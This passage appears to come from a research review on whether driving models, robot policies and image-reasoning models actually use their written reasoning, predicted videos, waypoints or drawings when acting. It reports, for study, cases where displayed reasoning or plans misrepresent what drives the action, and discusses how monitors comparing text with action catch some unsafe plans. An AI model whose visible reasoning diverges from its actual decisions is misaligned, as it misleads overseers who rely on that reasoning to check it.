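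Human judgements of Alpamayo-1.5 are more favourable. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of text and path from the model in simulated versions of real drives. They judged 100 of the texts reliable, meaning that the text matched the scene, proposed something safe and made sense. In 74 of these 100 cases, the path carried out the stated manoeuvre. This figure covers speed as well as direction, so it isn't directly comparable with 71 out of 155. Still, the mismatch rate of about a quarter among reliable texts seems a better estimate of how often the model departs from its text than a rate of half.

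The researchers judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. So a monitor can catch some dangerous plans by comparing the text with the path, even if nobody knows whether the text caused the path. Separately, 43 of the 50 unreliable texts made a claim about the scene that the images did not support. Only 16 of the 42 texts that proposed a lane change were reliable.

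Studies disagree about how much Alpamayo-1.5 uses its written reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* reports that the reasoning had no measurable influence on the model's path, even when rationales for emergency braking or sharp acceleration were inserted. Yu and colleagues cite another benchmark, VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning did shape its actions and that ORION's did not. The KAIST results are closer to VLADriveBench's for both models. The disagreement may come from the wording of the inserted text, since a model could reasonably ignore an instruction to brake hard on an empty road. This is only a guess, because no study has yet run the same edits through all three procedures.

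### Planning from the car's own motion

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) identified a likely source for paths that don't come from the written reasoning: the car's speed, its positions over the last three seconds and its next navigation target, all given as text in the prompt. They call these the textual priors.

The researchers built a training set of about 50,000 driving scenes from recorded drives. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each scene. It was given the correct positions of the surrounding objects and the path the human driver went on to take, and had to explain that path without revealing that it had been given it. The researchers then trained versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model, leaving out different parts of the data.

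The table gives their scores out of 100 for three-second plans. An open-loop test compares the plan with the recorded drive. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the plan, but here the other traffic does not react.

| Inputs | Written reasoning | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and textual priors | Yes | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images and textual priors | No | 92.6 | 92.6 |
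| Textual priors only | No | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images only | Yes | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The model planned just as well without the written reasoning, and still did when the images were removed too. Removing the textual priors made its planning worse. Over three seconds, a car mostly continues what it was already doing, so a model can score well by extending the car's recent motion.

Reasoning didn't matter more in difficult scenes, although it does matter more for language models on difficult problems. In the hardest category, which included turns and lane changes, the model with no images or reasoning scored 91.5 in the open-loop test and the full model scored 91.3. Removing the textual priors lowered the score by 47 points in these scenes, compared with 18.5 in simple ones. A model may not need a long chain of reasoning in a scene that is hard for a driver if its input already shows that the car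 has begun to turn.

These comparisons show that the reasoning was not functional, but they involve separately trained models. A model trained without text may learn a different way to plan. Some developers rely on this when they leave the reasoning out of part of the training (reasoning dropout). To find out whether a finished model uses its text, researchers have to intervene on that model.

The study does include such an intervention, although Manalu and colleagues criticise it for lacking one. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in a trained model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the model's open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. However, the score is too coarse to show that the path stayed the same. At three seconds, a plan counts as a miss only if a waypoint is more than 6 metres off, and it fails the other distance criteria only if the average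 error is more than 8 metres. An effect as large as the one the KAIST team measured in Alpamayo-1.5 could easily leave the score unchanged.

A test on the textual priors is more convincing. The researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded history, so that a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right. They didn't change its current state or the images. The model's planned manoeuvre reversed direction, but in every output they inspected, its written reasoning still correctly supported the original direction.

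The plans also overreacted to small errors. When the prompt gave the car a false sideways speed equal to 10% of its forward speed, the end of the path moved by an average of 5.9 metres, more than twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. GPT-4o, a much larger model that the researchers had not trained for driving, also gave correct reasoning while its path followed the false speed, but its path shifted less, by 2.6 metres.

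The result depends on how developers supply the data. These models received the car's motion as a list of numbers, in the same form as the path they had to output, which made the pattern easy to copy. The result therefore does not show that every driving model ignores its reasoning, and Alpamayo-1.5's response to edited text suggests that some models use theirs.

### Training a model to be consistent

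Rewarding a model for accurate driving does not reliably improve its explanations. Foutter and colleagues compared an Alpamayo model on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, with a human annotator judging the reasoning. The paths often became more accurate even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers therefore trained their own planner with a separate reward for consistency.

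Their planner describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names the decision from a fixed list and outputs 24 waypoints covering six seconds. They check five links in this chain:

1. The scene description matches the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the scene description.
3. The decision follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the decision.
5. The path carries out the justification.

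The last check closes a loophole. A path might fit a broad decision such as "yield" even though the car never slows down as the justification says it will. If R(k) is 1 when check k passes and 0 when it fails, the consistency of the whole output is

F = R(1) × R(2) × R(3) × R(4) × R(5)

so one failure makes the output inconsistent.

Foutter and colleagues argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness. In their ideal model, each step depends only on the step before it, so every check should pass if the judge is perfect. But consistency is not sufficient, because a model can pass all five checks and still compute its path in a way that bypasses the written steps.

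Even the proof that consistency is necessary assumes that a model whose steps depend on each other also makes those steps sensibly. Suppose a model describes a cyclist who isn't there and brakes because of that description. Its output fails the first check, although the text caused the braking. The five checks therefore measure a mixture of accuracy, good logic and agreement. Developers want all three, but none is the same as faithfulness.

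The researchers turned the checks into a reward by training a critic called Pinocchio, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates the probability that each check passes. They trained it on 40,000 examples labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro, some of which contained deliberate errors, such as a justification taken from another scene. On 100 examples, Gemini's labels matched the majority label of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy was 87%.

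The planner's reward combined three parts:

reward = −ADE + Σ log P(k) + format

Here ADE compares the path with the human driver's, P(k) is Pinocchio's probability that check k passes, and the last term rewards output in the right layout. Because of the logarithm, a single badly failed check adds a large penalty. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the total penalty is about 0.5, but one probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

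The researchers trained the planner on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 German scenes. A planner rewarded only for a low ADE passed all five checks in 43.4% of cases, while the one trained with Pinocchio passed them in 61.4%. Its ADE was 3.7% higher, at 4.32 metres instead of 4.17. That is a small increase in error given how much more often the text agrees with the path, although nearly four in ten outputs still failed at least one check.

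A simpler method achieved most of the gain. It used an ordinary vision-language model to reward a planner by comparing its output with a reference answer. That planner passed all five checks in 57.5% of cases, with an error of 4.28 metres. Pinocchio's planner had an advantage because it was trained to score well with a critic that had learned from Gemini's judgements, and Gemini also graded the final results.

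Another comparison planner was trained with a reward that was closer to an intervention. The reward was higher when the planner's path was more probable after its own reasoning than after reasoning taken from other cases with different decisions, which encourages the path to depend on the text. Its consistency was 43.9%, almost the same as that of the planner rewarded only for accuracy. The researchers did not edit the finished planners' reasoning to see whether their paths changed to match, so we don't know whether Pinocchio's planner relied on its text more than the others did.

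### Five scenes against three

Faithful reasoning ought to help most in unusual situations, where a car can't rely on behavior learned in training. Foutter and colleagues tested this by having Gemini add a hazard to 66 ordinary German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's output before and after the change. An output counted as an overall success only if the reasoning and the path were consistent with each other and with the hazard.

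Pinocchio's planner succeeded in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6% (about three), which the paper describes as a 1.6-fold improvement. The planner rewarded only for accuracy also succeeded in three. A difference of two scenes could easily be chance, so the result doesn't establish that training for consistency makes a car respond more faithfully to hazards.

The text and path also received separate scores. Pinocchio's planner changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes, compared with 16 for the accuracy-only planner and 10 for Alpamayo-1.5, but its reasoning earned full marks in only 12 scenes. In at least 9 of the 21 scenes, then, the car reacted suitably to a hazard that its text did not properly identify or respond to, so someone relying on the text would have missed the reason for the manoeuvre.

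The opposite failure also occurred. When the researchers added a cyclist to one scene, the accuracy-only planner wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, but it steered without slowing. Pinocchio's planner wrote that it would brake and did so.

### Checking a robot's actions against its plan

Robot arms can have the same problem even when the text is right. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model to write a plan ending with the next step, such as picking up the soup. When they trained and tested it on ten familiar household tasks, its written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. The robot might grasp the cream cheese after writing that it would pick up the soup.

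Their remedy works while the robot is running and needs no further training. After the robot has written its next step, the method does the following:

1. The model generates ten possible action sequences for that step.
2. A simulator predicts how each would end.
3. GPT-4o looks at images of the predicted result and judges whether the step has succeeded.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

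With the largest training set, this raised success from 89% to 97% on familiar tasks, from 38% to 53% on new combinations of familiar skills, and from 25% to 45% when the background and camera position changed. With the smallest training set, it did not help on new combinations (18% before, 16% after). The method can only choose among the sequences the model proposes, and that model may have proposed few good ones.

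All these tests took place in simulation, where the method could try each sequence in an exact copy of the robot's surroundings. A real kitchen has no such copy, so the robot would need a world model or a detailed digital replica, and errors in either would affect which sequence it chose. GPT-4o also sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was holding an object, especially when something blocked the view. Each check took 7 to 10 seconds but ran in the background.

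Wu and colleagues say their method enforces faithfulness, meaning that the result of the action matches the plan. The method also makes the action depend on the text, which a match alone would not ensure. If somebody changed "soup" to "butter" in the written step, GPT-4o would reject the sequences that ended with soup in the gripper, and the robot would pick up the butter if any of the ten sequences did so. This dependence comes from the selection process around the model, so it gives people a reason to trust that the robot will do what it has written but does not show how the model came up with the ten sequences.

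## Do robot actions follow the predicted path or scene?

People can compare a robot's movement with a predicted path or video in much more detail than with a written step such as "pick up the soup". Researchers have begun to edit predicted scenes and paths to find out whether the robot uses them, much as others edited the written reasoning of driving models.

The results depend heavily on where the prediction comes from. When a user draws a line for MolmoAct to follow, the line shows which bowl the user wants, which the camera image does not. A path that a robot generates itself adds no such information, because the robot computes it from an image and an instruction that are usually available to its action network too. A robot may therefore follow a supplied path closely even if it hardly depends on its own.

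### How predicted frames reach the action

Most world-action models generate their outputs by denoising. They start from random numbers and turn them, over a series of steps, into latents for the future frames and a short sequence of actions. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, compared six ways to connect the frames to the actions:

| Design | How the model generates frames and actions | Can the action use the predicted frames? |
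|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Separately, from the same scene and instruction | No |
| Video-to-action | Frames, then an action based on them | Yes |
| Action-to-video | An action, then frames that show its result | No |
| Bidirectional | Each can read the other | Yes |
| Joint | Both together, in one process | Yes |
| Causally interleaved | In turn, as one sequence ordered in time | Yes |

All six designs can produce a video that matches the movement. In the action-to-video design, the video predicts the action's effects, so it could warn people of an accident but can't be the source of the action. In the unconditional design, the video and the action match only because the model learned both from the same recordings. Zhang and colleagues point out that joint generation can make the two more consistent, since the model learns them together. As with MolmoAct's path labels, this consistency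 doesn't show that one causes the other.

Zhang and colleagues also describe systems that tie the robot's movement more closely to the generated video. These systems estimate hand position, object pose or optical flow from the video, and use the estimates to derive or guide the movement. If the movement comes entirely from those estimates, a mistake in the video will carry over to it.

Other systems never finish generating the video, and their action networks use features from inside the video model. In *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026), access to features for future moments raised a policy's success rate from 53.6% to 58.5%. The model generated no future frames while acting, so there was no picture of the prediction to inspect.

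### Adding noise to an imagined future, or reversing it

To test whether reading the predicted frames helps, Tang and colleagues compared the joint design with the unconditional one, and the bidirectional design with action-to-video. The relevant difference in each pair is whether the model can read the frames when predicting the action.

LIBERO-Plus changes the camera angle, lighting, object layout and other conditions from those in training. On this benchmark, the models that could read the frames succeeded more often, by 16.14 percentage points in the first pair and 14.93 in the second. On RoboCasa-GR1, a set of 24 tabletop tasks for a simulated humanoid in familiar conditions, those same models did slightly worse, by 2.33 and 4.00 points.

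Because these comparisons involve separately trained models, the researchers also edited the futures that the joint and bidirectional models generated. Each future consists of two slots of latents, an earlier one and a later one. The researchers left the current frame unchanged and made two kinds of edit:

- **Noise:** they mixed each slot with fixed random noise at a strength of 0.10, 0.25 or 0.50, while preserving the average and spread of its values.
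- **Reversal:** they swapped the two slots during the last 25%, the last 50% or all of the denoising.

The table gives the effects of the strongest edits.

| Edit | Conditions | Change in predicted actions | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Familiar and changed | Under 1% | None of any substance |
| Reversal | Familiar | 2.30% to 2.41% | 6.08 to 11.08 points |
| Reversal | Changed | 12.79% to 14.36% | 24.24 to 32.37 points |

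The reversal result is good evidence that the generated future affects the robot's actions while it is working. The effect was much larger in changed conditions, where the robot could rely less on behavior learned in training. In familiar conditions, the generated future influenced the actions without improving the results, as the displayed target did in the toy policy.

The noise result is less encouraging for anyone who inspects the robot by watching its predicted video. Viewers look at the video's content, such as which cup the hand approaches and how it grips the handle. Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies relied mainly on the order of the predicted future and largely tolerated damage to its content. If that is right, a viewer could describe everything in the video correctly and still miss what the policy used.

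However, adding noise doesn't test how the robot responds to a different, coherent future. A frame mixed with noise at a strength of 0.50 may still show which cup the hand is approaching. These models also learn to generate videos by removing noise, so their action networks have probably been trained on many noisy futures. A stronger test would keep the camera image the same and replace the predicted future with an equally clear one in which the hand reaches for another cup. If the real hand then went to that cup, that would show that the content of the predicted future affects the robot's actions after all.

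Reversing the two slots has a similar problem. The predicted future now jumps to a later moment and then goes back, which the training videos would rarely show, so the policy may fail because the input is unfamiliar. Reversal also changes the content at each moment, and with only two slots it is hard to separate the effect of order from the effect of content. The drop in success shows that the policy used the predicted future, but not that it followed a plan in it.

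Some other results do suggest that order matters. The causally interleaved design had the highest success rate of the six on LIBERO-Plus, at 77.33%. A variant that generated its frames in order but gave every action access to the whole predicted video reached 79.84%. On recordings of real robots, the interleaved design predicted human operators' actions somewhat better than the unconditional design, with a mean squared error of 0.0666 compared with 0.0730. The researchers did not run the models on a physical robot, and they caution that larger models might behave differently.

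How much a policy uses its predictions may also change during a task. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) reports that the policy's sensitivity to the near, middle and distant parts of the imagined future varied with the stage of the task. A version that generated only actions tended to fail more often before the robot touched anything, while it was searching for the object or approaching it. An average over the whole task could therefore hide a stage in which the predicted scene matters a great deal.

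### When the video is right and the movement is wrong

A robot's model can predict the correct outcome and the robot can still fail to produce it. *Making Foresight Actionable* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a humanoid robot with an apple and a banana in front of it. When the robot was told to put the banana in a box, the model could generate a plausible video of the arm moving towards the banana, but much of the action network's attention was on the robot's other hand, which was not moving.

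The researchers then edited the video model's internal activity one location at a time and measured how much the action changed. In the example they show, replacing the activity with its average value had the largest effect at the location of a person in the background. Setting it to zero had a large effect across the whole background. Watching the predicted video would not have revealed that the background affected the action.

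This example does not seem to be typical. Qiu and colleagues also compared edits to the area where the hand meets the object with edits to the background. Editing the hand-object area had 8.41 times as much effect on the actions as editing the background when they replaced the activity with its average, 1.95 times as much when they set it to zero, and 0.99 times as much when they shuffled it. So the actions usually depended more on the hand-object area under the first two edits, and about equally on both areas under the third.

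To address this, they trained the video model's features to resemble those of DINOv2, an image network that represents objects more distinctly. Success on familiar tasks rose from 34% to 80%. The ratios increased only modestly, to 10.31, 2.82 and 1.01, so greater reliance on the right area may explain only part of the improvement.

A simpler reason not to treat this model's video as its plan is that the robot also doesn't need a finished video to act. To save time, the action network takes its features from a single pass of the video network, when the future is still pure noise. Finishing the video for a viewer takes further steps that don't change how the robot moves.

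Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, measured the gap between imagined and actual outcomes more systematically. Their model generates a video and a sequence of actions together. They gave the actions to a separate world model, which generated a video of their predicted outcome, and used the same automatic classifier to judge the last frame of both videos. During training, the share of imagined videos that showed success rose from 18% to 50%. The share of predicted outcomes that showed success stayed between 6% and 13%, leaving a gap of 41 percentage points at the end of training.

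Errors in the separate world model may explain part of this gap. On real robot arms, the model succeeded in 43.4% of trials before any further training, averaged over four tasks. That is much closer to the success rate in its own videos than to the rate the world model predicted. The two figures may come from different stages of training, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to treat the 41-point gap as a measure of how often the robot departs from its video.

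The researchers then used the mismatch as a training signal. They froze the part of the model that generates video and rewarded the model for actions whose predicted outcome resembled the imagined video, frame by frame. The reward also favoured a final frame that resembled a picture of the completed task. Average success on real robots rose to 75.1%. This is a promising way to make actions agree with a displayed plan. But they did not edit the trained model's imagined videos, so the result doesn't show whether its actions depend on the video or whether both have become better at the same tasks.

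### Following a marker, a picture or a route from outside

Robots respond more clearly to geometry they are given. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated homes with instructions such as "reach the second tool from the left". One set of 469 trials used new object arrangements, and another set of 700 kept arrangements from training but changed the instruction to name a different target.

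Some versions of the policy also received either a copy of the camera image with a dot on the correct target or a separate heatmap centred there. The simulator supplied the target's true position. The table shows the share of trials with each outcome. "Strict success" means completing the task. "Soft success" also includes trials in which the robot was heading for the correct target but had not committed to a target when time ran out.

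| Policy | New arrangements, soft | New arrangements, strict | Changed instruction, soft | Changed instruction, strict | Changed instruction, wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 41.6% | 27.9% | 16.1% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| Dot | 60.3% | 44.8% | 38.0% | 24.9% | 43.9% |
| Heatmap | 59.3% | 39.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% | 46.0% |

Without a dot marking the target, the policy mostly went for the object it had learned to reach for in that arrangement. Similarly, the robots that Jiang and colleagues tested kept going for the object in the original instruction. When the instruction changed, the dot more than doubled soft success. But the robot still chose the wrong target in 43.9% of those trials, even with the right one marked on its image, so a correct state supplied from outside can fail to override a learned habit.

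The versions with and without markers are again separately trained policies, but Chen and colleagues also tested a single policy with both true and predicted dots. The policy had been trained with true dots, and the predicted dots came from Qwen3.5-4B, the vision-language model on which it is built. Soft success on new arrangements was 60.3% with true dots and 48.8% with predicted ones, so the position of the dot affected the policy's success.

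The predicted dots also show the limits of that dependence. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-4B pointed to the right place only 46.6% of the time, even when small errors were allowed. If the policy had succeeded at its usual rate with a correct dot and always failed with a wrong one, its soft success would have been about

0.466 × 60.3% ≈ 28%

The actual figure was much higher, so the robot probably often headed for the correct target despite a misplaced dot. This suggests that the robot combined the dot with information from the image and the instruction, although the estimate is rough because the pointing test used different examples.

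Whole images can also guide a robot. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) describes policies that receive an image of the scene as it should look when the task is done. The researchers varied only the program that generated the images, not the policies. For one policy, success on single tasks was 50.3% with images from an ordinary image editor, 73.1% after they trained the editor for this purpose, and 73.6% with real images of the completed task, so the content of the image clearly mattered. Unlike the models that Tang and colleagues edited, these policies receive their goal from a separate program, and the better images were coherent and showed the right outcome.

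The strongest effect comes from a system that steers the robot towards a planned route while generating each movement. *Cairn* (Kratimenos, Daniilidis and Chatzipantazis, 2026) adds a separate planner to π0.5. Once the robot has grasped an object, the planner proposes three-dimensional routes for the object, including how it should turn to fit past obstacles. At each denoising step, a correction moves π0.5's planned actions closer to the next point on the chosen route. In 1,941 simulated scenes with displaced objects and obstacles, success rose from 24.5% to 95.1% without further training of π0.5 itself.

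People have good reason to believe that the route shapes the movement in Cairn, because the correction makes it do so. The same was true of the method in which a simulator and GPT-4o select actions that match a written step. But Cairn's route also depends partly on π0.5, because Cairn chooses and adjusts the route using a movement that π0.5 generates but the robot doesn't carry out. The displayed route therefore reflects both the planner's knowledge of the obstacles and how π0.5 would have moved on its own, and people can't separate the two by looking at it.

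Depth has helped less when supplied to a robot policy as input. In *VisualThink-VLA*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen policy up to six kinds of visual cue and trained a selector to choose among them. They kept object locations, edges, recent motion and spatial relations, but dropped depth and object outlines, which the selector rarely chose and which hardly improved success. Each cue was a short list of numbers, so a full depth map might have helped more. The result is still a reason not to assume that a robot relies on depth just because depth seems relevant to reaching for things.

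### Erasing the waypoints that a robot set for itself

Some robots have a planner that outputs waypoints and an executor that turns each waypoint into movement. The executor can usually also see the camera images and the instruction, so it could depart from the plan. Xie, Ma and colleagues built such a system from π0.5 to test whether the executor follows the plan (*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, 2026).

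Each waypoint contains a target position for the arm, a command to open or close the gripper, and the number of steps the movement should take. To erase the target, the researchers replaced it with the arm's current position, so that the plan in effect told the arm to stay where it was. They kept the images, the instruction and the random noise the same. Because the executor starts from random noise, its movements vary a little even when nothing else changes, and the researchers used this variation as their yardstick:

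S = (typical change in action after erasing the target) / (typical change in action after drawing new noise)

They also measured how much the robot's success depended on the targets:

U = success with the original plan − success with every target erased

For the ordinary version of the executor, S was 0.6% and U was zero. Erasing the target changed the movement less than a hundredth as much as chance variation did, and the robot completed just as many tasks. The executor responded much more to other inputs. Swapping the main camera image changed its actions by 281% of chance variation, and swapping the instruction changed them by 158%. Lengthening the planned movement by four steps changed them by 19%, so the executor used the plan's timing but made almost no use of its destination.

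The robot succeeded in 91.0% of the long LIBERO tasks and displayed a destination for every movement, so a viewer would have had no reason to doubt that the destinations guided it. This is the clearest case so far of a self-generated geometric state that looks like a plan but has practically no effect on the action.

Xie and colleagues then fed the target more directly into the executor, at every layer. They built one version without safeguards and another in which they added noise to the targets during training, hid the targets in 15% of training examples, and used the direct connection only in the early, coarse stage of generating a movement.

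| Executor | Effect of erasing the target (S) | Response to the camera image, compared with the ordinary version | Success with the original plan | Success lost when targets are erased (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0.0 points |
| Direct connection, no safeguards | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| Direct connection, with safeguards | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

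Without safeguards, the executor followed the displayed plan closely, as an inspector would want, but it relied on the plan so much that the robot was nearly useless. In the training data, the distance from the arm's current position to the target is roughly the sum of the movements in between, so the executor could learn to divide that distance into steps without looking at the scene. It failed to correct its course when needed, and it ran out of time in every unsuccessful trial.

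The version with safeguards is the better compromise because its targets influence the movement and the robot succeeds more often than before. But the robot still completed 88.8% of the tasks after the researchers erased every target, so in most trials the images, the instruction and the rest of the plan were enough. Erasing the targets tests only whether the robot needs them. The researchers did not test whether the arm would follow a target moved to another object.

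They trained each version once and ran the erasure test only in simulation. On a real two-armed robot, successes rose from 46 to 51 out of 60 with the safeguards and the direct connection together, a difference that could easily be chance. The ordinary executor was also their own adaptation, so the 0.6% figure does not describe the released π0.5 or every robot that plans in waypoints.

### Why training often weakens the connection

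Some developers let a robot depart from its prediction. In *Say, Dream, and Act* (2026), the action model uses imagined frames as examples rather than strict commands. It also receives real images, so it can correct mistakes in the imagined ones. This is sensible because a video model may put a cup a few centimetres from its true position. But the robot can also depart from a correct prediction, and people who see only the prediction can't tell when this happens.

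*π0.7* (2026) describes another precaution. This policy can receive a picture of the next subgoal from a world model. In training, its developers used real frames from the recordings as subgoal pictures, three quarters of them from up to four seconds ahead and the rest from the end of the current step. They also added many examples with generated pictures instead, so the policy trains on the kind of imperfect pictures it will receive in operation. Where a generated picture differs from what happened in the recording, the policy presumably also learns to give the picture's details less weight.

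Xie and colleagues suggest that an executor may ignore its target, even when nobody intends it to, if each situation in the training data goes with only one target. The image then already determines where the arm should go, so the waypoint adds no information. *Entangle* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a robot shown a video demonstration may recognise the task and perform it in its usual way instead of following the demonstrated movements. The remedy is to train the model to distinguish different ways of carrying out the same task, so that recognising the task is no longer enough.

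## Do answers depend on the pictures a model makes while reasoning?

Models that answer questions about images can also produce pictures while reasoning. To decide which of two cups is closer to the edge of a crowded table, a model might enlarge that part of the photograph, draw a line from each cup to the edge, and look at the result before answering. These pictures are easier to test than a robot's plan, because researchers can replace a picture and check whether the answer, usually a word or a letter, is still correct.

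Models get these pictures in three ways. Some request a crop, which is an enlarged piece of the original image. Others write an instruction such as "circle the bus", and a separate program draws it. Unified multimodal models generate new images with the same network that writes their text. Generating images is slow. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) reports 142.8 seconds per question with generated images and 10.0 seconds without. In all three cases, the model's input contains both the new picture and the original image, so the model can answer from the original without using the new picture.

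A model can produce a picture that serves no purpose. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked what a glove in a street-food photograph is made of. The model writes a short program that displays the same photograph again, without cropping or enlarging it, and then answers. A model without tools answers correctly on its first try.

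### Correct and corrupted drawings

In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test. They collected 1,200 problems in 12 categories, grouped into diagrams and puzzles, computer-generated 3D scenes, and real-world scenes. To make sure the problems required seeing the images, they had one model describe each image in words and another try to answer from the description alone. They discarded any problem the second model solved in at least three of five attempts.

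Four models then attempted every problem in four settings:

1. The model reasons in text about the original image.
2. The model also writes drawing instructions, but nothing carries them out.
3. An image editor carries out each instruction and returns the new picture.
4. The editor returns a natural-looking picture in which something relevant to the question is wrong. The model gets no warning.

The table shows accuracy on all 1,200 problems, and then on the 200 problems about 3D scenes.

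| Model | Text only | Planned, not drawn | Drawn | Wrongly drawn | 3D, drawn | 3D, wrongly drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 67.5% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 57.0% | 40.0% |

Drawing did not help overall. GPT-5.5 did 5.6 percentage points worse with drawings than with text alone. Only GPT-o3 improved, by three questions out of 1,200.

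One reason is that the drawings in the third setting were often poor. On geometry problems, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 81% with text alone to 46% with drawings, compared with 55% when the drawings were deliberately wrong. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded one key drawing from each attempt on a scale from 0 to 1. The instructions averaged 0.96 to 0.99 for targeting something relevant, but the drawings averaged only 0.59 to 0.63 for matching the instructions.

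Better drawings would probably not have changed accuracy much. Once a model had written a sensible instruction for a drawing, seeing the result added almost nothing. When a drawing earned full marks, accuracy was 1.2 points lower on diagrams, 0.3 points higher on 3D scenes and 0.9 points higher on real-world scenes than when the model planned a drawing but none was made.

Wrong drawings cut accuracy by an average of 13.6 points in 3D scenes. The drop was 19.5 points for GPT-o3 but only 5 for GPT-5.5. In the other two groups, the average drop was less than half a point.

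Accuracy misses some of the influence, because a model can switch from one wrong answer to another. Between the third and fourth settings, GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 52.0% of problems, although its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. The other models changed between 32.7% and 54.2% of their answers. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, since the models generated new reasoning in each setting.

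The wrong drawings also varied in quality. When people checked 120 of them, only 68 met all five criteria, which included changing something relevant and leaving the rest of the image alone. On those 68 problems, the wrong drawings lowered the models' accuracy by 8.8 points. That is a difference of only six questions, but it suggests that the full results may understate the effect of well-made wrong drawings.

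### Why a picture can matter without helping

The results for 3D scenes look contradictory at first. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 63.4% with text alone, 63.6% with drawings and 50.0% with wrong drawings. Two different quantities are involved:

usefulness = accuracy with drawings − accuracy with text alone = 0.2 points

dependence = accuracy with drawings − accuracy with wrong drawings = 13.6 points

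Suppose a model can already count four spheres in the original image. A drawing that marks those four spheres isn't useful because it adds nothing, but a drawing that marks five may lead the model to answer "five". Usefulness measures what a drawing adds to what the model could work out without it, while dependence measures how far the model follows the drawing when it contradicts what the model would otherwise work out. A model that always follows its drawings but never needs them would score zero on usefulness and high on dependence. The toy policy's displayed target also had influence without being useful.

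Conversely, a model may benefit from deciding what to draw but not from the drawing itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best when it planned drawings that were never made. The average across the four models in 3D scenes was also highest in this condition (64.9%), though both margins were small.

An improvement in accuracy, or the lack of one, therefore doesn't show whether a model used its picture. Even if the answer depends on the picture, it may not have originally come from it, since a misleading drawing could presumably overturn an answer the model had already formed, just as misleading text can.

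GPT-5.4 also graded how far each model's later text used the drawing. In 3D scenes, wrong drawings lowered scores by 3.5 points where the text had ignored the drawing and by 15.5 points where it had clearly used it. But in real-world scenes, wrong drawings did not lower scores on the problems with the top grade. A sentence such as "the highlighted region shows a laptop" is therefore weak evidence that the highlighting affected the answer.

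### Swapping the crops

Crops are easier to study because no editor has to draw anything. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six openly available models on questions about small details in large images, using three interventions. The first switched cropping off. The second left it on but replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random part of the image. The table shows the results on V\*, one of their five benchmarks.

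| Model | No crops | Own crops | Random crops | Reached the crop limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |

Cropping improved accuracy by at most 6.9 points here, although Mini-o3 gained 21.3 points on a harder benchmark. DeepEyes, Thyme and Pixel Reasoner answered about as well with random, irrelevant crops as with their own, while the other three models became much less accurate.

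The collapse in accuracy overstates how much evidence those three models got from their crops. They often wrote that a crop did not match the request and requested another, until they reached the limit without answering. They also did far worse with random crops than with none, so the test measured disruption as well as lost evidence. When the researchers forced an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal. Still, a model must process what a crop shows to report that it doesn't match the request.

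The third intervention avoids this problem by replacing a single crop and reading the model's preference immediately afterwards. Let g be the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. The contribution of the crop's content is then

g(after the real crop) − g(after a random crop)

Everything the model wrote before the crop, including the request for it, is the same whether the crop is real or random. For DeepEyes, g rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, so most of the increase in confidence came from requesting and receiving a crop, regardless of what it showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the increase came from the crop's content.

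Even Qwen3-VL-8B requested many crops it didn't need. In 64% of cases, g was already above 0.95 before the crop, and the crop's content added almost nothing. In the remaining cases, it added 0.55 on average. The zooming looks the same in both cases, although only about a third of the crops had much chance of affecting the answer.

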